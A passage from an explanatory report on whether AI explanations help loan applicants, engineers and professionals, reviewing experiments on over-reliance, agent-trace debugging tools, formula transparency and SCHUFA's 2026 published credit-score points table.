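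Lenders also have a reason to hold some things back. Tomsett and colleagues note that an applicant who understands a system well might game it. For example, someone who owes 4,500 could pass without repaying anything by raising their card limit from 5,000 to 22,500, which would reduce their card use to 20%. Similarly, Langer and colleagues note that tests for job applicants may become useless if people learn exactly how to score well.

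For the loan, this is a better argument for changing the formula than for hiding the reason. The lender could measure total debt against income, which a higher card limit would not affect. Withholding details is easier to justify in fraud detection, where a criminal could use a precise explanation to work out which check to avoid.

Zhu and colleagues warn that sharing one record can also turn one account into the authorised interpretation, and that people may need independent accounts to challenge it. If the trace contains a payment that the credit bureau wrongly recorded as missed, all four versions will repeat the mistake. Comparing them will not reveal it, but the applicant's own bank statement could.

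## Do explanations help technical staff and professionals do their work?

An engineer or a loan officer can have the right information about a refused loan and still misuse it. When researchers planted faults in a model or gave professionals bad advice, explanations often failed to reveal the problem and sometimes made people more likely to accept it. Results have been more encouraging for tools that help engineers see what an AI agent did.

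### Data scientists and six planted problems

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model trained on 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average in the data, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing values. The model then predicted unusually high incomes for 38-year-olds.

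Five participants had SHAP charts for a model made of many decision trees. The other six had a *generalised additive model* (GAM), a readable model that has a separate curve for each input factor and adds up the results. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems.

| Planted problem | Noticed by (out of 11) |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
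| Age 38 stands in for missing values | 4 |
| Two factors contain the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours fall into arbitrary categories | 3 |
| Federal employees appear under three different names | 1 |

An experienced analyst could have spotted the most commonly noticed problem without looking at a chart. Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

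Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. For about half, the researchers rearranged the names on the charts so that the least important factors appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model but were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable, and just as willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two-thirds thought the model was ready for use.

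People using the GAM read their charts more accurately than people using SHAP and found the task less demanding. This gives some support to readable models, although chart design may also have contributed to the difference.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A model can give accurate answers for a bad reason. For example, it might detect arthritis in X-rays by recognising a hospital's tag on the image, and then fail at other hospitals. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations reveal such shortcuts. The researchers trained image models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, then compared the explanations with those from normal models.

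The researchers tested attributions, which highlight parts of an image, and rankings of the training examples that most influenced a prediction. They also tested *concept activation*, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the user specifies, such as stripes. Attributions and concept activation could reveal the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for, but were less effective at revealing the blur. When the researchers examined only images without the added signal, none of the methods reliably showed that the model was faulty. Attributions also sometimes highlighted a tag that the model did not use.

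Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Without explanations, the median rating for a faulty model was 4. With explanations, it was 3 among people who were not warned about shortcuts, so they hesitated but did not reject the model. Among people who were warned, only those using concept activation gave it a median rating as low as 2.

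*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a different way to measure whether they do. But an engineer still has to recognise the sign of a fault when an explanation contains one. An engineer who suspects that a lending model uses postcodes as a substitute for ethnicity can test this by changing the postcode, while one who doesn't suspect it may look at the same attribution and see nothing wrong.

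### Putting attributions into words

Engineers also have to explain results to colleagues. Evite and colleagues interviewed one person who had to simplify Shapley charts by hand for a business team, and a finance professional who uses language models to make the values easier to understand. Using a language model saves work but can add errors. A model given −75 for card use might write that heavy card use "suggests financial strain", although the number is only the amount by which card use moved the score. Another interviewee stressed the need for constant manual checking.

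Speed also affects whether anyone uses an explanation. One interviewee told Evite and colleagues that financial crime investigators have one to three days to clear a case, and another, familiar with customer service, said nobody would use a model that took an hour to respond. The interviews identify problems that occur, but 20 participants are too few to establish how common they are.

### Debugging AI agents

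When an AI agent fails, its trace may run to hundreds of lines. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) reports that even experienced developers find such traces hard to understand. A general-purpose chatbot's explanations of the traces varied in quality and rarely included specific, tested advice on fixing the failure.

*AgentStepper* (2026) describes a tool that lets developers step through an agent's run one event at a time. The tool summarizes each event in one sentence and shows every change to the code. Twelve computer science students and PhD candidates each answered questions about one run and tried to find the bugs behind two others, half of them using the tool and half using ordinary logs.

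The tool made little difference to general understanding, with median scores of 67% against 64%. But its users found the bug in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 12 for people with logs. In one case, the agent received a message that its edit had succeeded, although the edit had never reached the code. The tool's users could see that the code had not changed. The paper reports that the advantage in finding bugs was statistically significant, but for each bug the difference was three people out of five against one out of six. A few unusually skilled participants could account for much of it.

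*From Watching to Steering* (2026) found a similar benefit with 20 people who had used coding agents. They answered multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done, where it had gone wrong and why. They were faster and more accurate with a visual display of the trace than with the agent's own text display.

Rewriting an error message seems to help less. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), a language model rewrote Python error messages, either as concise instructions or with more guidance on how to reason about the error. Programmers thought the new messages were better but did not reliably fix more bugs, work faster or need fewer attempts. A plausible reason is that AgentStepper showed people facts that were hard to find in the logs, while the rewritten messages mostly put existing information into clearer words.

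### When professionals follow the wrong advice

*Over-reliance* means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. The automation bias that Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions leads to over-reliance. An explanation can reduce one problem while making the other worse, as in this invented example of a loan officer who reviews 100 applications:

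| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice that the officer follows (out of 84) | 76 | 80 |
| Wrong advice that the officer rejects (out of 16) | 8 | 4 |
| **Correct decisions** | **84** | **84** |

The officer's overall accuracy stays the same, so a lender that measured only accuracy would not notice that the officer now catches only half as many of the system's mistakes.

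Bansal, Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). They recruited 1,626 online crowd workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a US law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. In most earlier studies the AI had been much more accurate, so people would have done best by always agreeing with it.

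On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When the words behind the AI's answer were highlighted, people were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference. For both the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because people could easily spot the AI's mistakes.

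### Doctors and a biased model

Medical professionals can also be misled. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%.

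Each participant then saw advice from a standard model on three cases and from a deliberately biased model on three others. About half the participants also saw explanations.

| Advice | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Many clinicians followed its advice even though its heat map highlighted areas of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia.

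The heat map explanations recovered about 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, but this gain was not statistically significant (uncertainty range −2.7 to 7.2 points). They may have helped a little, but they probably did not undo the harm.

Other medical studies also suggest that most of the benefit comes from the advice itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with its predictions. Adding highlighted images raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain. The review rated only eight of its studies, or about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

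Some favourable results come from experiments that could not have detected over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports that explanations improved accuracy, but all the advice in the experiment was correct, so someone who accepted every recommendation without reading the explanation would have done perfectly. More broadly in medicine, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that most studies reported benefits from people working with AI, but the studies usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than what happened to patients.

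### What 106 experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it expresses differences in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how much results typically vary.

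People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average.

The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task may be better at recognising when the AI is wrong. If so, training loan officers to assess applications could help more than adding another chart to their screens.

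A reanalysis of the same studies suggests that explanations can help when people also learn the correct answer after each case. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) compared experiments that gave participants this feedback with experiments that did not. When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people had both explanations and feedback, the pair performed 0.30 standard deviations better, but that estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no benefit.

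Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback, and none compared otherwise identical groups with and without it, so something else about those experiments could explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues gave their participants immediate feedback, and explanations still brought no overall improvement, so feedback may help but not be enough.

A loan officer would also struggle to get this kind of feedback. The lender may wait years to learn whether an approved borrower repays, and it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Officers could practise on old loans with known outcomes, but they would learn much more about mistaken approvals than mistaken refusals.

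### Why explanations persuade people

One proposed cause of over-reliance is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Some data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study trusted the charts because the software was popular or because they had never seen a model presented so openly. One said that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Bansal and colleagues also cite psychological research showing that a person's explanation can make listeners agree even when it is wrong.

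This can't be the whole cause, because the people who saw rearranged charts in Kaur and colleagues' survey trusted the model less, so they were paying some attention to the content. Checking an explanation also takes effort. In Bansal and colleagues' study, 17% of the people who described using explanations for reviews said they had used them to check the AI, compared with 2% for the harder law questions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that more detail can make a model's mistakes harder to notice.

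Ramachandram and colleagues describe research by Han and colleagues in which laypeople's trust depended on how faithful an explanation was, while experts' trust depended on how well it matched what they already believed. An officer who thinks short employment is risky might therefore accept a wrong refusal that mentions it and dismiss a correct one that gives an unfamiliar reason.

### Ways to reduce over-reliance

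A lender can make the system's claims easier to check by linking each one to its evidence, as Kim and colleagues' LEDGER does. A heat map on an X-ray doesn't allow this check, because a doctor can't tell whether the patient has pneumonia just from seeing which parts of the image the model used. The AgentStepper experiment supports linking claims to evidence for engineers, who could compare a success message with the code. The experiment is weaker evidence about loan officers, who often have no correct answer to compare with a score.

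The lender could also ask officers to record a provisional decision before they see the score. In Bansal and colleagues' study, the law questions had the AI's answer in a separate panel, which encouraged people to think for themselves first. They used the AI to double-check their own answers more often than they did with the reviews, and working with it improved their accuracy by about 20% relative to working alone. But the reviews differed in task as well as layout, so the comparison doesn't show that the order caused the improvement. Recording a decision first takes time, but the log would also show whether the score changed the officer's mind, which could help a lender in Colorado prove that a review was independent.

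The evidence on showing uncertainty is more direct, but mixed. Some participants in Bansal and colleagues' study made their own rules, such as trusting the AI only when its confidence was above 85%. The researchers also tried explaining the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with uncertain advice less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. They may have realised that the AI could be wrong but not known the right answer. Confidence figures also don't protect people from errors the system makes with high confidence.

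Vaccaro and colleagues suggest dividing the work instead, so that the AI handles only the parts it does better than people. A lender could let software calculate the score while officers check documents and unusual circumstances. Only three experiments in the meta-analysis divided tasks in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant.

### Were the experiments fair to explanations?

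Defenders of explanations argue that many studies used artificial tasks. Berger and colleagues cite Hullman and colleagues, who point out that some experiments gave participants too little information to identify the right answer, however rationally they behaved. Following the AI may have been their best option. Even the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study worked from written cases and could not examine the patient or order another test.

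This is a good reason to doubt the exact size of the effects, but less reason to dismiss them, because Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, and their studies included doctors as well as crowd workers.

Poor quality does not fully account for explanations' failure to improve decisions. Bansal and colleagues compared AI-generated highlights for beer reviews with highlights chosen by experts. More people found the experts' highlights useful (53% against 38%), but they did not make significantly better decisions with them.

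The older findings may not apply fully to current AI. Most of these experiments used highlighted words, charts or heat maps, while today's language models can write an argument and answer questions about it. A loan officer could ask which document supports a claim and then check that document. But a fluent argument might also be more persuasive when it is wrong, especially since a model's stated reasons may not match how it reached its answer. The closest older evidence comes from the law questions, where experts wrote the explanations as arguments. Those explanations also made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

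Current models are also much more accurate. In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, when the AI was better than the person, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. A lender with a very accurate model might therefore make more mistakes if loan officers could override it freely. However, an officer may know something that isn't in the model's data, such as that the applicant has just paid off a credit card.

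A lender can test its explanations by giving officers past cases in which some of the advice is known to be wrong. If officers who see the explanation catch fewer of those mistakes than officers who don't, the lender should change the explanation or remove it from the screen.

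## How much information is too much?

The invented lender's formula has only three factors, so the lender could easily print it in full in every refusal letter and show it on every loan officer's screen. But in some experiments, people made worse judgements when they could see a model's formula, and in another, disappointed students trusted a grading system less when they saw more of how it worked. In 2026, the German credit bureau SCHUFA published the points table behind its new score, but some of the people it scores still couldn't tell why their rating had fallen.

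### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked online workers to estimate the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a linear formula, like the invented lender's, and used either two facts about each apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, but only some participants saw the formula.

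The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. Everyone practiced on ten apartments and then worked through twelve more. People with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own price estimate.

People who could see the two-factor formula were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-factor version. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

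The last two apartments were unusual. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers made up one of the apartments, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula valued it at $700,000 more than an otherwise identical apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't, even though the $350,000 figure that caused the mistake was on their screens. The other apartment was less unusual, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and seeing the formula made no significant difference to how far people departed from the prediction.

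The people who saw the eight-factor formula had the most information but did worst on ordinary apartments. They were the least accurate at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices, and their price estimates differed most from the model's predictions. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they found the same pattern in a second experiment with 750 people, where they divided the prices by ten to bring them closer to typical US prices. The second experiment also reproduced the main findings of the first.

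### Why did people miss the mistake?

In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they learned that there was a model. This time, people who saw the formula corrected the inflated price about as well as people who didn't. Looking at each apartment for themselves first may have helped them notice the unusual ones.

The fourth experiment tested this idea with 800 people. Half of them saw a message in red when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, people who saw the formula but not the message made worse estimates for these apartments than people who saw neither. With the message, estimates improved and the formula no longer made a significant difference.

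Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the apartment itself because the formula gave them too much to take in. Another possible cause in the first two experiments was that people who could see the formula correctly guessed that the model would predict a high price, and their guess was still on the screen when they made their own estimate. The problem remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guess, so the guess can't be the whole cause. However, the researchers did not measure what people paid attention to, and a two-factor formula isn't much to take in. Seeing the calculation may also have made the inflated price look justified. The warning could have counteracted either effect.

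A loan officer could make a similar mistake with the misread payslip that gave an applicant 130 months in the job. If the applicant is 22, an officer with the formula on screen might check that the points add up to 565 and approve the loan without noticing that the applicant would have started the job at 11.

The formula still helped the researchers, who designed the unusual apartments after reading it and seeing that it overvalued bathrooms. This would have been much harder with a black box. An engineer looking for weaknesses in a model therefore needs the multipliers, while someone judging a single case may be better off looking at the facts first. The participants were also laypeople who were seeing the formula for the first time. A loan officer who has used the same formula for years may find it less distracting.

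### A disappointing grade

In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec tested three amounts of explanation on students in an online course. The students graded one another's essays, and their certificates depended on the grades. An algorithm adjusted each grade to allow for harsh, generous or unreliable markers.

The idea came from a university class with uneven marking. The students were relieved when the instructor promised to adjust their grades, but became upset again when they saw both the original and adjusted grades.

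In the experiment, 103 learners each received their grade with one of three messages. The shortest said only that the grade came from their peers. The medium message added that a statistical procedure had adjusted the grade for the peers' bias and accuracy. The longest also showed the individual peer grades and how the procedure had adjusted them.

Learners then answered four questions about the grading, and Kizilcec averaged their answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. The learners had already graded their own essays, and Kizilcec counted a grade as lower than expected if it was more than two points below the learner's own.

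| Message | Trust when the grade was lower than expected | Trust when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only (39 people) | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure (34 people) | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and individual peer grades (30 people) | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners who received the medium message trusted the system as much as everyone else did, but those who received the shortest or longest message trusted it much less. Among the other learners, the message they received made no significant difference to their trust.

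The six groups in this table averaged only 17 people each, so the exact numbers could easily change in a larger study. The messages also differed in more than length. The medium message presented the adjustment as a way to make grades fairer, while the individual grades in the longest message gave people something to object to. For example, a learner with a final grade of 6 might discover that two of three markers had given them 8. A message without those grades might have kept the learner's trust, but it would also have hidden a reasonable ground for complaint.

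### Trust, understanding and the ability to act

An explanation can help people understand a system without making them trust it more or helping them correct its mistakes. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the simple formula understood the model better, as shown by their ability to predict its output. They also reported 0.25 points more confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, than people who saw only the output of the eight-factor model. But they followed its advice no more closely, and they were worse at correcting its largest mistake. In the second experiment, the formula again improved understanding but did not significantly raise confidence.

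Kizilcec's trust score partly measures understanding, because one of its four questions asked how well people understood the grading. Learners reported better understanding with the medium message than with the longest one, so some of the apparent loss of trust may have been confusion. Kizilcec did not test whether any of the messages helped learners spot a wrong grade or write a better essay.

Being able to act matters most for a refused applicant. A letter that reveals a false record of a missed payment is a good letter, even though it should make the applicant trust the lender less. Neither experiment tested how many reasons such a letter should contain, so they neither support nor contradict the US commentary's advice that more than four are unlikely to help.

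### SCHUFA publishes its points table

SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany. Banks, online shops and mobile phone companies use its scores to decide whether to offer someone a contract. Huertas writes in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that the old scores were based on about 250 data points. Businesses used six scores for different industries, while consumers saw a separate score that did not match any of them.

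On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a single credit score based on twelve published criteria. Each criterion is worth a set number of points, which add up to a score between 100 and 999. Consumers and businesses see the same number, and SCHUFA calls it the world's first "completely transparent" credit score. SCHUFA has described the change as voluntary, but according to Huertas, commentators thought the EU court's rulings had made greater transparency practically unavoidable. The court had rejected bare formulas as explanations because they are hard to understand, but SCHUFA's new formula only involves adding up points.

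The table below gives the main steps for each criterion. Most come from SCHUFA's pages, but the points for credit lines, new instalment loans and remaining loan terms come from *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026), a guide from the finance website Biallo. The last two columns show the score of an invented consumer who has lived at the same address and used the same bank for ten years, then moves to another city for work and opens a second current account there.

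| Criterion | Points | Before the move | One month after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | None: 264. Just settled: 100. Settled one year ago: 135. Two years ago: 152 | 264 | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | Under 3 months: 0. One year: 12. Ten years: 49. Twenty years: 69. No contract: 18 | 49 | 49 |
| Age of oldest credit card | Under 6 months: 0. Five years: 59. Fifteen years: 81. No card: 24 | 59 | 59 |
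| Time at current address | Under 7 months: 0. Ten years: 63. Twenty years: 94 | 63 | **0** |
| Age of newest credit line | Under one year: 0. Over two years, or no credit line: 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards in the past 12 months | None: 117. One: 82. Two: 44. Three or more: 0 | 117 | **82** |
| Inquiries from outside banking in the past 12 months | None or one: 99. Two: 71. Three: 40. Four or more: 0 | 99 | 99 |
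| New instalment loans in the past 12 months | None: 66. Three or more: 0 | 66 | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | Up to 3 years, or no loan: 61. Over 6 years: 0 | 61 | 61 |
| Instalment loan status | Repaid: 19. No loan: 9. Open, or ended badly: 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Mortgage, or guarantee for one | Yes: 55. No: 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Identity check on record | Yes: 38. No: 0 | 38 | 38 |
| **Total** | **100 to 999** | **861** | **763** |

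The move lowers this consumer's score by 63 points, and the new account lowers it by another 35. According to Expatica, a website for people living abroad, the top score class starts at 776. The consumer has therefore dropped out of the top class without missing a payment or taking out a loan.

### What can a consumer do with the table?

The consumer can check every number but can't do much to raise their score quickly. They regain 6 of the 63 points for the new address after seven months, and all 63 only after ten years. They regain the 35 points for the new account after a year. By then the score would be at least 804 if nothing else had changed, so waiting is the best way to return to the top class.

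SCHUFA advises people to pay their bills on time, take out one large loan instead of several small ones, and choose financial products they can keep for a long time. This is useful for planning, but it won't help someone who needs an apartment next month. People also can't fully control some criteria. SCHUFA explains that each shop or phone company decides whether to check a customer's credit, and a fourth such check within a year reduces the points for that criterion to zero.

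Some attempts to build a good record lower the score at first. According to SCHUFA, someone without a credit card gets 24 points, while someone with a new card gets none for six months and only 23 after a year. If the card is also their only new contract or inquiry that year, they lose another 35 points, so getting a first card initially lowers their score by 59 points. Few people would guess this without the table. SCHUFA adds 38 points as soon as a bank or another company reports that it has checked the person's identity, which is one of the few quick gains.

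A table like this can also pressure people into changing their behaviour. Some of those who complained to German consumer advice centres felt forced to consider their score before switching to a cheaper provider. The invented consumer, for example, might stay with an expensive bank and pay higher fees to protect 35 points.

### Which businesses use the new score?

A consumer who adds up their points correctly may still have the wrong score for the decision they care about, because the company making it may use one of SCHUFA's old industry scores. SCHUFA reported that about 25% of the companies that had used those scores were using the new score, and expected the share to reach about 50% by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their regulator and get its approval before they switch, so the old scores can remain in use until the end of 2028.

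According to Jäger, Christine Steffen of the North Rhine-Westphalia consumer advice centre objected that it was unclear which score a company would use in the meantime and how it would arrive at that score. A consumer with 763 points could be refused a loan because of an older score that they can't recalculate.

Even companies that use the new score can set their own pass marks. Banks may also check income and spending, which are not among the twelve criteria. The points table therefore covers the whole score but only part of the decision to refuse a loan.

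### What people complained about

vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report from the federation of German consumer organisations, examines complaints that people made to advice centres between March and May. The centres had written up cases that they found particularly striking. The study can therefore show what kinds of problems people had, but not how common those problems were.

Several people said their rating had become worse although their finances and payment habits had not changed. One had more than €300,000 available and no debts, but received a score of 695. Another said their rating had gone up under the old system just one day before it fell sharply under the new one. They couldn't learn why from the points table, because it shows how SCHUFA calculates the new score but not how it differs from the old one. They were asking a contrastive question in Miller's sense (why this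 rating rather than the earlier one), and answering it also requires information about the system SCHUFA replaced.

People who asked SCHUFA for an explanation sometimes received only general information. One person asked for information and a correction at the start of April and had heard nothing by early May. Another wanted to correct the record of how long they had lived at their address. SCHUFA would do this only if they bought and supplied an official certificate, and it didn't tell them where the wrong information had come from.

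Other people understood the criteria but rejected them. "What does my apartment have to do with my finances?" one asked. Another thought it made no sense to reward people for having had a credit card for a long time. A 22-year-old objected that SCHUFA was treating ordinary features of being young as signs of risk.

Scoring two invented people with the table tests the last complaint. Both have identity checks on record, no recent credit checks, and no history of loans or missed payments. The younger one opened an account four years ago, has no credit card and has just left home. The older one has had the same account and address for 20 years and the same credit card for 15. The younger person scores 737 and the older one 934, and the whole 197-point difference comes from the length of their records. SCHUFA does not use age as a criterion, but a 22-year-old is too young to have had a credit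 card for 15 years.

### SCHUFA's reply

SCHUFA had already responded to some of this criticism before the federation's study appeared. According to Jäger, it said that two-thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a "good" or "excellent" score and that the new score can improve quickly. But a third of that age group have neither rating, so the figure doesn't address the 22-year-old's complaint.

SCHUFA has a stronger answer on credit checks, whose weight it says it reduced from 40% in the old bank score to about 20% in the new one. This matches the table, in which the two criteria for inquiries are worth up to 216 of the 999 points. Several inquiries within 28 days also count as one, so people can compare offers without losing points for each comparison. According to the federation's report, SCHUFA says it is working on a solution for people who lose points when they switch providers.

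SCHUFA also published figures on the effects of the change. According to Huertas, 83% of people stay in the same score class, 9% move up and 8% move down, most often from "excellent" to "good". If the 8% applied to everyone in SCHUFA's files, more than five million people would have moved down a class. These figures are a better guide than the complaints to how common lower ratings are, but they don't show how many of the people who moved down were treated unfairly or had trouble getting an explanation.

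### Calculating a score, understanding it and accepting it

The invented consumer can calculate that moving lowered their score by 63 points. To understand why, they also need to know why SCHUFA counts time at an address. SCHUFA explains that people who have lived somewhere for only a short time are more likely to have payment difficulties. This explanation gives a statistical link but no cause, and Miller found that such explanations tend to leave people unsatisfied.

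SCHUFA gives a fuller reason for the 55 points it awards for a mortgage. It says banks check mortgage applicants particularly carefully and usually lend only to people whose finances are stable. A reader can then see why a large debt might be a good sign. To explain its scoring of addresses in the same way, SCHUFA would have to say what connects moving house with missed payments and how much the risk rises.

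Even then, the consumer might not accept the deduction as fair. They could believe SCHUFA's statistics and still object that they moved for a better job, which makes them more likely to pay their bills. More detail about the calculation would not resolve this, because the disagreement is about whether a company should judge one person by what usually happens to others.

These problems also need different solutions, and a longer explanation can help with only one of them. If the consumer's address record is wrong, SCHUFA can correct it and recalculate the score. If they don't know why their rating fell in March, SCHUFA could compare the old and new calculations for their case and explain what changed. If they think moving house should not count at all, SCHUFA would have to change the criterion, or someone would have to review their case individually.

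Publishing the table was still worthwhile. Before March 2026, the 22-year-old could only suspect that a short history counted against them. Now they can show how many points they lose because of it, and so can journalists, consumer groups and regulators. People may trust SCHUFA less as a result, but they have better grounds for challenging its criteria.

### Germany's new scoring law

Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG) applies from November 2026. The consumer federation vzbv describes it as the country's first comprehensive legal basis for scoring. It sets more specific requirements for transparency and for the data that scores may use. People still enforce their individual rights through the GDPR.

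The federation expects the law to strengthen consumers' rights but doubts that it will solve every problem in the complaints. It wants to know how people will find out whether a score affected a particular contract, and whether the law covers every credit score that companies buy from outside. It also asks how to stop criteria unrelated to payment from unfairly disadvantaging people, and how to take account of individual hardship. Such individual review might help the person with €300,000 and no debts, since none of the twelve criteria covers savings.

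vzbv's *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* also calls for credit bureaus to tell people whenever a company reports a payment default, and to have enough staff to answer questions. Such a notice would contain far less information than the points table, but it could arrive while the person can still do something about a mistake. SCHUFA calculates no score while a default is outstanding and instead tells companies that there is a payment problem, so someone could lose a contract over a false default before they know it is on their record.

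## How should an explanation be written and delivered?

Some of the people who complained about SCHUFA's new score could see every number and still didn't know what had changed. The invented lender could likewise send a correct letter that the applicant doesn't understand. It has to decide how much to include, whether to use words, charts or a chatbot, and whether to have a language model write the explanation.

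### Layers, reasons and one possible change

In a *layered explanation*, everyone gets a short answer first and can then see more detail. The lender could put the decision, the reasons and the applicant's options in the letter. A second layer could hold the full calculation, with the source and date of each figure. The third layer would be the trace, which a reviewer or regulator can check.

The evidence for layering is mostly indirect. In the apartment experiments, for example, people who saw a long formula all at once made the worst estimates. But some readers will never open the second layer, so the first should contain everything an applicant needs to contest the decision. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) describes a study of music recommendations in which people had to choose to open the explanations. The explanations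 raised the confidence of people who dislike effortful thinking and lowered the confidence of those who enjoy it. A follow-up study that showed everyone the explanations found no such difference.

The main part of that layer is a few ranked reasons in plain words. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's draft rules in October 2026, shows what a reason needs to contain. A job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to check. If the applicant learns that the employer counted four months of relevant experience against a requirement of twelve, they can dispute the record or how the employer applied the requirement.

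The letter should also include a counterfactual. Cau and Spano asked 288 people to decide on eight loan requests each, some with AI advice and one of four kinds of explanation. People found counterfactuals harder to understand than other explanations, but counterfactuals improved their overall accuracy. When the AI was right, people who saw counterfactuals followed its advice more often and found the task less demanding. Showing the weight of each factor brought no such improvement. But the participants were playing the lender, so the experiment doesn't show how much a counterfactual helps someone who has been refused a loan.

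Wording matters too. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts judged explanations against the GDPR's requirements. One set came from LORE, a method that suggests a change in the person's circumstances. The experts agreed that the format was unclear, partly because they couldn't tell what any other change would do. One called it "too difficult for a random bank consumer". They suggested adding ordinary text. The lender can state its counterfactual in one sentence that gives the amount and says that everything else stays the same.

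### Similar cases, charts and sliders

A lender can also explain a decision by showing similar applicants and what happened to them. This suits loan officers better than applicants, because an applicant might recognise a neighbour in the example. The evidence is mixed even for professionals. Cau and Spano cite an experiment on predicting incomes in which seeing similar cases made people more accurate when the AI was right. In another experiment, on share trading, people were more likely to follow a confident but wrong AI when it showed them examples than when it gave rules or factor weights.

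Charts of attributions work poorly for lay readers. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), 68 people answered questions about a credit model using either SHAP charts or text that a language model had written from the same values. On one question, 84% were right with the text and 34% with the charts. The gap was smaller on a second question (65% against 49%) and not statistically significant on a third (68% against 62%). Among data scientists, 92% thought the text would make a general audience more confident in their understanding, but only 39% said it did so for them.

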